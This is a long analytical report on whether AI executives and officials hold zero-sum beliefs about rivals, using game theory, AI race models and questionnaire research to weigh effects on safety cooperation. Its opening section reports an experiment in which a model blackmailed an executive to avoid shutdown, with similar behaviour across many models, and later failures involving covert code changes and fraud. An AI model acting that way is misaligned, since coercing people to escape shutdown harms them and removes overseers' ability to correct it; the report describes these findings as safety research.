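# Zero-sum beliefs among AI decision-makers and their effect on safety cooperation

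## What zero-sum beliefs are and how they could affect AI safety

A zero-sum belief is the belief that one party's gain must be another party's loss. Psychologists have found it in people's thinking about immigration, jobs, party politics and relations between countries. It matters whether the leaders of AI companies and governments think this way about their rivals, because competitors share several of the dangers of advanced AI. An accident with one company's system, for example, can hurt other companies and people who are customers of none of them. Rivals can reduce these dangers by helping one another in limited ways, but a leader who sees every benefit to a rival as a loss has a reason to refuse.

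Suppose researchers at an AI laboratory discover that their newest model, when working on its own with access to a company's email, will sometimes blackmail an employee who plans to shut it down. Rival laboratories build their models in much the same way, so their models probably do it too. The laboratory's chief executive has to decide whether to tell the rival laboratories.

Something close to this has happened. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment in which its model Claude learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at five that afternoon. Claude wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that the researchers then ran simulated scenarios on 16 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and found similar misbehaviour across the industry. Anthropic published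 the result, and in a 2026 follow-up it described four more failures, including covert changes to code and help with fraud, again in simulations and not in real use.

A chief executive who thinks that any help to a rival is a loss has a reason not to publish safety findings. The rival could fix its model without paying for the research, then win customers who might have come to the laboratory that found the flaw. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about why laboratories keep such findings to themselves, lists similar commercial motives, including the reputation of being "the only safe lab" and a head start if regulation tightens. Staying silent also seems harmless to the executive, because a scandal over the rival's model would hurt the rival and so, by the same reasoning, help the executive's own laboratory.

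A chief executive without the zero-sum belief would also count the sales she would lose by warning a rival, but she would weigh them against the benefits. A scandal at the rival could lead to hasty regulation of the whole industry and scare away every company's customers, and a rival she warns this year may warn her next year. She might still keep quiet if the lost sales were large enough.

### Games, and beliefs about games

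The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two have no common interest. Chess is the usual example. The psychologists Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Zero-Sum Mindset & Its Discontents* that such games are rare in real life, since even a tennis match gives both players some exercise.

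Most rivalries are what the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called mixed-motive games, in which the sides compete over some outcomes and share an interest in others. He used Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty to show how these differ from zero-sum games. The two are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. The game is zero-sum if Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one. It is mixed-motive if both win something by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another. They then disagree about where to meet, but both want to meet.

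Schelling distinguishes pure conflict from mixed games by plotting every possible outcome as a point on a graph, with its value to one player on the horizontal axis and its value to the other on the vertical. If every pair of points slopes downward, any change that benefits one player hurts the other, and the game is pure conflict. If at least one pair slopes downward and at least one slopes upward, the game is mixed. Competition between two AI companies meets this condition. "We lead the market" and "they lead the market" form a downward pair, because each company prefers to lead. "They lead and nothing goes wrong" and "they lead and their model helps somebody cause a disaster" form an upward pair, because the disaster hurts both companies, unless the trailing company profits from it. One upward pair is enough to make the game mixed, but working out how much of the contest is shared interest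 takes a payoff table.

Whether a game is zero-sum affects how a sensible player behaves. Schelling observed that promises and threats are irrelevant in pure conflict, because any tie between the players must work against one of them, who can refuse it. Players benefit from secrecy in pure conflict, but from disclosure where their interests coincide. A leader who treats a mixed game as pure conflict will therefore hide things that would be better revealed and ignore offers worth hearing. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Schelling's hopes for nuclear restraint depended on the rivals having a non-zero-sum relationship and recognising that they did.

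That recognition is a matter of belief. *The Psychology of Zero-Sum Beliefs*, a 2023 review by the psychologists Shai Davidai and Stephanie Tepper, defines a zero-sum belief as the subjective belief that one party's gains inevitably come at other parties' expense, regardless of the actual distribution of resources. This definition leaves open whether the belief is true. A chess player who believes this about a chess game, for example, is right. So evidence that a leader holds a zero-sum belief does not by itself show that the leader is mistaken.

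Research often discusses two variants of zero-sum beliefs. The first is asymmetric. Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people are readier to think that others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense, even though a zero-sum relationship logically runs both ways. An executive with this belief would see a rival's breakthrough as a setback for her company, but her own company's breakthrough as good for the world. The second variant is the zero-sum mindset, a tendency to see relationships as zero-sum across many areas of life. Someone can hold a particular zero-sum belief without having this mindset. For example, a minister may see AI as a zero-sum contest with one foreign government without seeing trade or marriage as zero-sum.

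### Four things that look like the belief

Zero-sum beliefs are most often confused with competitiveness. In UBC Psychology's *New research*, an interview about a later study with more than 10,000 participants in six countries, Andrews Fearon describes competitiveness as a drive to succeed and the zero-sum mindset as an idea about how success works. In the study, people with a stronger zero-sum mindset were more willing to use cut-throat tactics, as competitive people are, but they were also more inclined to avoid competitions altogether, which competitive people seldom do. People can also compete hard without holding zero-sum beliefs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his company has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. He wants Anthropic to win that competition, but he also wants the other companies to get better at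 safety.

Distrust is doubt about what the other side will do. Somebody can see a large shared interest in a deal and still expect the rival to cheat, in which case inspection would help. A person with a zero-sum belief could trust the rival to keep every promise and still see no deal worth making, so inspection would not help. Distrust and zero-sum beliefs do tend to occur together. Andrews Fearon and colleagues showed 821 American adults short ambiguous sentences, such as "Someone bumps into you", and asked whether words like "accidental" or "aggressive" were related to them. A stronger zero-sum mindset predicted more hostile readings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25. This is a modest link that accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences between people, so the two are unlikely to be the same thing. However, the respondents were online workers who earned two dollars each, and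 nobody knows how closely suspicion and zero-sum thinking are linked in professional negotiators.

A preference for being ahead is harder to separate from a zero-sum belief, because the two can produce identical behaviour. If a deal gives one side a gain of x and its rival a gain of y, a side that cares only about relative gains, meaning the gap between the two, values the deal at x − y. If the rival feels the same way, it values the deal at y − x, and the two values always add up to zero. The preferences have made the game zero-sum, and neither side has made an error. Milder versions of the preference leave room for agreement. If each side subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, a deal that brings each of them 10 is worth 5 to each. A leader with a zero-sum belief would deny that a deal could bring gains to both sides, while a leader who wants only to stay ahead would accept that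 it could but not value it. The difference matters for any remedy, because better information might correct a belief but won't necessarily change what a person wants.

The remaining case is the leader who correctly judges that interests conflict. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says that joint safety research between states may advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival's strategic capabilities more than one's own, expose sensitive technology, and give a hostile partner openings to do harm. A minister who turns down a joint project on those grounds could be reading the situation accurately. Companies can face a similar conflict. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a mathematical model in which firms see enormous value in being first to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that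 can do most of what human minds can. In the model, more competition can make that race riskier even if no firm misjudges its rivals. An observer who saw only the firms' behaviour might wrongly attribute it to a zero-sum belief.

### Who decides, and about what

This report is concerned with the beliefs of decision-makers, the people who can commit an AI company or a government to a course of action, such as chief executives, ministers, heads of state and senior negotiators. An engineer's opinion matters to the extent that it influences one of them. Decision-makers are few and seldom fill in psychologists' questionnaires. Most of the evidence about zero-sum beliefs comes from students and from paid volunteers like the 821 Americans above, and separate evidence is needed to show that it applies to heads of state.

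AI decision-makers decide on safety cooperation, which means information sharing, mutual restraint or shared checking between rivals to lower the risks of AI.

Information sharing is the most developed form of safety cooperation. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. Sharing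 depends on trust, and the brief warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear a competitive disadvantage. The brief names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI, whose model was among the 16 that Anthropic tested.

Mutual restraint means that rivals each slow or limit development on condition that the others do the same. That condition is hard to meet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They were describing a mixed-motive game, in which each side would lose by stopping first but all might gain from an arrangement in which nobody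 has to.

Shared checking lets one party examine another's systems. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests, to find problems that each company's own tests had missed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the exchange as a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. Such an arrangement gives a competitor a close look at a company's weaknesses, so zero-sum beliefs should discourage shared checking especially strongly.

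### The claims that have to hold

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) contains an early version of the worry about zero-sum beliefs. Cooperation often starts only when several parties know that they share a concern, so a mistaken impression that they don't share one could damage cooperation on safety. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. For it to apply to the people now in charge, four claims must all be true: leaders hold zero-sum beliefs about their rivals, those beliefs go further than the facts warrant, the beliefs change what the leaders choose, and those choices weaken the commitments that companies and governments make to one another. If each claim independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24 per cent.

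Any of them can be false even if the others are true. Leaders constantly talk about races, but a chief executive who tells legislators that the country must beat its rival may be asking for lighter regulation and may privately hold a milder view. Leaders may also believe the race is zero-sum and be right. If the first company to reach some threshold really does take everything, there is no false belief to correct. A zero-sum belief can also help make itself true. Andrews Fearon and colleagues propose that people who expect antagonism behave in ways that produce it, so a rivalry that starts with some shared interests might come to look more and more like pure conflict.

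Whether zero-sum beliefs change what leaders do is just as uncertain. A leader who holds them may still share safety findings because staff insist on it or the law requires it. Silence alone is also poor evidence of what a leader believes, since leaders without zero-sum beliefs may share nothing either. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several innocent reasons for silence, including the time it takes to write up results and the danger that a published flaw will help criminals, and its author suspects that these explain most of the safety work that laboratories leave unpublished.

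Commitments have mixed causes too. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary and narrow, as one would expect if its members feared helping one another. But the Forum says that the narrow scope keeps the information useful to the teams who receive it, and it also had to design the exchange to comply with antitrust law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* puts its hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. This body would be a larger test, and the rules that the three companies accept for themselves will be more informative than their agreement to meet.

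Each claim needs to be tested separately and in order. The first question is how zero-sum the competition actually is, because we can't tell whether a belief is exaggerated without knowing what an accurate one would be.

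## Check how far AI competition really is zero-sum

Suppose two chief executives both believe that half of whatever a rival gains comes out of their own company's earnings. The first sells to a fixed group of customers who buy from one firm or the other, so nearly all of a rival's gain is her loss. The second works in a growing market, where a rival's success also draws in new buyers, so he loses about a tenth of what the rival gains. The first therefore underestimates the conflict, and the second overestimates it. For AI, estimates of how far the two sides' interests conflict differ enormously, and much of the disagreement is about which of two simple games the AI race resembles.

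### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In both games, two players choose between restraint and racing, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in how tempting it is to race while the other player shows restraint.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, each player does better by racing, whether the other races or holds back. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each player would gain by breaking the promise if the other kept it.

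The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A share of a stag is worth more than a rabbit, so a hunter should help hunt the stag if he expects the others to do the same. If he expects them to leave, he should go after a rabbit. In an AI race with this structure, each developer does best by matching what it expects the others to do, whether that is restraint or racing, so the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other.

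The same two rivals can face a prisoner's dilemma in one decision and a stag hunt in another. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as its example. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a country that has them alone can take 2 from its opponent. A country then gains a net 1 if it builds alone and loses 2 if only its opponent builds. If both build, the result is a standoff and each loses 1. These payoffs make the decision to build a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to use the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because a country that expects its opponent to hold fire gains nothing by starting a war that would destroy them both.

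The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that global AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, partly because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. For example, anyone can download and run the open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is true of the models, but it doesn't settle which game the countries are in, because even if two armies can run the same software, only one of them may get the advantage of having had it first.

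### A worked example

Suppose two AI developers can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but their order makes this a stag hunt.

Let w be the share of the rival's gain that a player counts as its own loss, so the player sees its payoff as its own gain minus w times the rival's. The payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 already include any real harm from the rival's success, so a positive w subtracts something beyond that harm. This extra loss may reflect an error, if the player overestimates how much the rival's gains hurt it, or a preference, if the player hates being behind.

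| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Player's payoff | Rival's payoff | Payoff as the player sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4w |
| Race | Restrain | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 3 | −3w |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2w |

If the rival restrains, restraint looks worth 4 − 4w to a player and racing looks worth 3. Racing therefore looks better when w is above 1/4. A player with a w that high will race even if the rival is certain to hold back, so that player sees the stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma.

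Zero-sum thinking does damage well below 1/4, because nobody can be certain what a rival will do. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint then looks worth p(4 − 4w) − (1 − p)3w, and racing looks worth 3p + (1 − p)(2 − 2w). Restraint is at least as good as racing when

p ≥ (2 + w) / (3 − 3w).

A player with no zero-sum belief needs p to be at least 0.67 to hold back. The threshold rises to 0.78 when w is 0.1 and to 0.92 when w is 0.2. So a player who sees an 80 per cent chance that the rival will hold back will also hold back if w is 0.1, but will race if w is 0.2. One such player is enough to end mutual restraint, because a rival that expects it to race does better by racing too, and each then gets 2 instead of 4.

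Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman's proposed pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would raise that confidence, p, without requiring either side to trust the other. Leaders can also misjudge p by misreading what their rivals believe.

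The more a player gains by racing alone, the less zero-sum belief (w) it takes to prevent restraint. If t is the lone racer's payoff, the highest w that still allows restraint is 1 − t/4. That limit is 0.025 when t is 3.9 and 0.5 when t is 2.

If t is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma even for players with no zero-sum beliefs. Such a player gets 5 instead of 4 by racing when the other player shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 by racing when the other player races, so it races at every value of p. Correcting beliefs would not change this, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would make mutual restraint stable.

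*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists five conditions that make cooperation between states more likely: each side gains little by exploiting the other, loses little if exploited, benefits a lot from mutual cooperation, does badly under mutual hostility, and expects the other to cooperate. The first four are payoffs in the table, and the last is the value of p. A negotiator can try to change any of them without changing anyone's beliefs about zero-sum games.

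### When being ahead matters in itself

Scholars of international relations have long argued about relative gains, which is in effect an argument about w. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states judge a deal partly by who gains more from it, because a partner's gain today may become a threat tomorrow. He wrote a state's payoff as its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more. After rescaling, this is the formula used above, with w equal to k/(1 + k), so the limit of 1/4 for w corresponds to a k of 1/3. In the example, a player who races alone gives up one point and finishes three points ahead, which is worthwhile for anyone who values a point of lead at more than a third of a point of gain.

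In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less among several. Suppose a player cares only about how much more it gains than its rivals do on average, and can make a deal that gives it and a partner 4 each. With one rival, the deal is worth 4 − 4 = 0. With four rivals, three of whom get nothing from the deal, the rivals gain 1 on average, so the deal is worth 3. Refusing is also risky, since two of the others may make the deal instead. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. On this reasoning, a wish to stay ahead should obstruct agreements between the United States and China more than agreements among half a dozen AI companies.

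Robert Powell argued in 1991 that even a state that cares only about its own welfare, and not about being ahead, has reason to worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them against it. This can happen when war would do so little damage that it is a real option. Such a state has little to fear from being behind for a while if the lead will soon disappear or the leader can't use it to coerce anybody.

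A current dispute fits Powell's account. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal, an agreement to slow the growth of AI capabilities, if it leaves China permanently in second place. A Chinese negotiator could object to such a deal without holding any zero-sum belief, because a freeze would turn a lag of some months into a lasting one. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China, which would reduce the benefit of refusing without changing beliefs about the race.

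### Models of the AI race

The payoffs in the worked example are assumptions. Formal models of AI races are meant to derive payoffs from factors that are observable in principle, such as the number of competitors and the danger of moving fast.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later modellers treat as the starting point, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as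 its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. These effects balance when the safety level s equals μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

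With two teams and μ at 0.5, the risk is 75 per cent when e is 1, 50 per cent when e is 0.5, and zero when e is 0.25. The risk depends on the e that the teams act on, whether or not it is correct. If each team would really lose only 0.25 from a rival's success, but both act as though they would lose everything, their mistake raises the risk from zero to 75 per cent. This is the clearest theoretical reason to care about zero-sum beliefs, but it depends on the model's assumptions that safety and speed trade off one for one and that every team has the same e.

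The risk also depends on the number of teams. With e at 0.5, it rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the model mentioned earlier, in which more competition can make the race riskier. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves a larger share of it to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for each of them. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. By the same reasoning, a chief executive could consistently warn of disaster and keep building.

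Having more competitors makes any one rival's gain less important in Snidal's analysis, but it strengthens the incentive to hurry in the race models. Nobody has put the two effects into one model and measured which is larger, so the case for expecting companies to cooperate more easily than states is weaker.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development while acknowledging that it could bring catastrophe, even though standard investment theory predicts that investors facing great uncertainty will wait. It models the race as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

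*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) offers the most direct test of which game the countries are in. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and a stag hunt if it is less.

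Suppose that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate and end up with 6 each, instead of the 7 each would get if both held back. If the shared cost is 2, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends on three disputed quantities: how large the prize for being first is, how much haste improves the odds of winning it, and how much danger haste creates.

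When c is zero, the two countries' payoffs in the model add up to A + B whatever they do, so one can gain only at the other's expense, even if the runner-up does very well. Their only common interest in the model is avoiding the shared danger. Real countries have others, including trade and joint research, so the model probably makes the contest look more zero-sum than it is.

Its terms also help with smaller decisions than whether to race. Suppose a company with the same stakes warns a rival about a dangerous flaw, and this raises the rival's chance of winning by one percentage point. The warning reduces the company's expected payoff from the race by 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, and is worth giving if it lowers the company's own expected loss from an accident by more than that. Many exchanges of safety information could meet this condition even when the prize is very large, because they reduce a shared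 danger and barely affect who wins. A pause affects the odds much more, so a leader might reasonably refuse one and still share what her safety team has found.

Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds, with interim returns. If AGI is probably far off, these returns matter more, and countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side does. This works if mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual racing, but each country must also be able to tell when its rival has accelerated. If AGI seems close, the prize outweighs the interim returns, and a leader may lose interest in restraint simply because her forecast has changed.

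In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the haste in AI development comes from competition for a commercial prize. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for the prize but share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the difference in speed to competition for the prize, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, competition's share is 44 per cent.

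These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the real race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. This result depends less on the exact numbers.

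The models also differ on openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. In Gan's, laboratories that publish all their capability findings at once slow down to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead. These results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry only if there is still a lead to protect. Real publication is partial and delayed, so a laboratory can still get well ahead.

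In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is true in a stag hunt if p is high enough, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintains that states can verify, report and independently audit limits on AI development. If so, inspection would raise p and early detection would lower the payoff from racing alone, which could turn some prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts, though it would not persuade a government to hold back if it expects to win everything by arriving first.

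### The case that the winner takes everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known case that the AI race has a decisive winner. *Against racing to AGI* quotes him: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He adds that the free world's survival will be at stake. The argument is that a small lead may grow into a large one because AI can speed up AI research. The leader could then use its advantage to gain better weapons, cyberattack capabilities and economic power until its rival could not resist. The rival would then have lost its independence, and its share of any new medicines would do little to make up for that.

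A lead of a few months in AI may matter more in future than it does now. The foreign-policy analyst Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, observes that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, and concludes that neither country is likely to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. But in Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to cover the second. A rival three months behind would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top, and would get there three months later unless the leader had used the time to stop it.

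Drexel's historical comparison also supports both sides. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, though many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting advantage. Yet Drexel thinks it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had got the bomb first. A minister could therefore doubt that winning the AI race would bring lasting dominance and still be terrified of losing it.

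A winner-takes-all contest isn't zero-sum if both sides can lose control of the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause. In its winner-takes-all case, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. The paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched states that are fairly sure of what it takes to win will both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which a mutual pause is stable but so is a mutual race. Once C reaches about 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival races.

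The disagreement is therefore partly about how losing to the rival compares with catastrophe. A leader who thinks foreign domination would be nearly as bad as human extinction has a C close to 0, and in this model she should race, even if she has made no factual mistake. A leader who thinks extinction would be many times worse than defeat has a large common interest with her rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that this common interest is unusual because an AI that escapes control threatens its developer too, whereas a missile mainly threatens the enemy. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

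How close the race is also matters. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. Roussel and colleagues also find a mutual pause easiest to sustain when the states are nearly equal, even though the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. In their formulas, if one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the leader is willing to pause at any C, but the laggard won't join until C reaches about 3.6. For equally matched states, the threshold is about 1.6. A government that builds up a large lead before it negotiates may find that its rival has less reason to agree.

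Acting on the winner-takes-all view can increase the danger to both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if all parties placed enormous value on arriving first, they would have less time to make AI safe, and the United States and China would find it much harder to cooperate on essential safety research. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't settle what a government should do if its rival refuses.

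One fact that would help decide between the two views is whether leads grow as AI does more of the research. If followers keep matching the leader's capabilities within a few months, and the capability gap stays small, a decisive lead becomes less likely. If the gap widens even though the delay stays at a few months, that would support Aschenbrenner's view.

Another question is whether the leading state in AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it altered the nuclear balance, a state that fell behind could lose its main protection against coercion, and the contest would be close to zero-sum. If it mainly spread destructive capabilities, the same terrorists and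 small states would threaten both superpowers, which would share an interest in stopping them.

The size of the danger matters just as much. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but can't if it is high. Evidence that powerful AI is easy to control would therefore remove much of the common interest and strengthen the case for racing. Evidence that control gets harder as systems improve would do the opposite, if leaders on both sides believed it.

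While these facts remain uncertain, a leader's belief has to be judged against a range of estimates of how zero-sum the competition is. The range is narrowest for sharing safety findings. Accidents and misuse can hurt both sides, so a leader who sees no possible benefit in helping a rival this way is very probably wrong. The range is much wider for a pause between the United States and China. A minister who thinks that contest is mostly zero-sum may be exaggerating, but calling the belief a bias requires showing that a lead would be temporary or that the shared danger is large.

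## Measure the belief with a questionnaire

Psychologists usually measure zero-sum beliefs by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "Successes of some people are usually failures of others" and averaging the answers. The result depends heavily on the statements. An American chief executive might reject that statement, agree that China's progress in AI is America's loss, and see no such conflict with another American AI company. Anyone writing a questionnaire for AI leaders therefore has to decide how general the statements should be, whose gains and losses they describe, and which rival they name.

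### General scales

The Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about life in general, including one that compares life to a tennis game, where a person wins only when others lose. Three are about money, including "If someone gets richer it means that someone else gets poorer". In 2015 the psychologists Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke published a test of the scale with 6,138 people in 37 countries. Those who scored higher tended to trust others less, have lower self-esteem and see themselves as poorer than other people.

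*A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test, with 11,368 people in 43 countries. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.85 overall, 0.87 in the United States and 0.82 in China. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Average scores were higher in poorer and more collectivist countries. *Belief in a zero-sum game and subjective well-being across 35 countries* links high scores to lower life satisfaction, and *A Warrior Society* links a country's average score to its military spending.

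All 11,368 people were college students, with an average age of 21. UChicago News' *Listen to grandma—life’s not a zero-sum game* reports on a study in which people, especially young people, tended to misjudge which situations were zero-sum. Student scores may therefore be a poor guide to chief executives in their forties or ministers in their sixties.

Andrews Fearon and colleagues developed the zero-sum mindset scale after finding a problem with three statements about money. When they gave 821 Americans these statements and five general ones, people agreed much more with the economic statements, by 0.83 of a standard deviation. The gap was wider in Italy, where average ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.7 for the general statements and from 3.8 to 5.1 for the economic ones. A high score on all eight might therefore come from somebody who thinks the rich exploit the poor but sees nothing zero-sum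 about friendship or science. The researchers dropped the economic statements, reworded the other five, and later added two that reject zero-sum thinking, such as "One person's success is not another person's failure".

Andrews Fearon and Götz, in *The Zero-Sum Mindset*, report an alpha of 0.85 for the final seven items. Scores were also fairly stable among 1,898 people they measured more than once, at intervals of five days to nine months. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if nobody's score changed, was between 0.77 and 0.83.

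The mindset also predicts lower cooperation in some experiments. In the United States, India and Pakistan, people with high scores have a stronger wish for quick, definite answers and less interest in other people's perspectives. The result closest to AI rivalry is that, in all three countries, people who scored one standard deviation higher saw relations between their own group and a rival group as more zero-sum by about a third of a standard deviation. In Pakistan, the rival group was Indians. With a link of this size, someone with a low general score could easily see one particular rival in zero-sum terms.

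General statements also leave respondents to choose their own examples. In a pilot study with 103 Americans, Andrews Fearon and Götz asked people what they had been thinking about when they rated the items. Respondents mentioned politics, economics, school and sport. One low scorer had thought of trade that benefits both parties, while a high scorer wrote that "Capitalism is all about crushing the poor." A chief executive who rejects the tennis comparison might be thinking of her marriage, and we could then learn little from her answer about how she views a rival laboratory.

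### Specific beliefs

People see some issues as zero-sum and not others. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) reports six studies with 3,223 participants, which found that American liberals and conservatives both see life as zero-sum when it benefits them to do so. Conservatives were more likely to think that immigrants get richer at the expense of people born in the United States, while liberals were more likely to think that higher business profits hurt wages. A questionnaire that averaged answers on the two topics could give both groups the same score.

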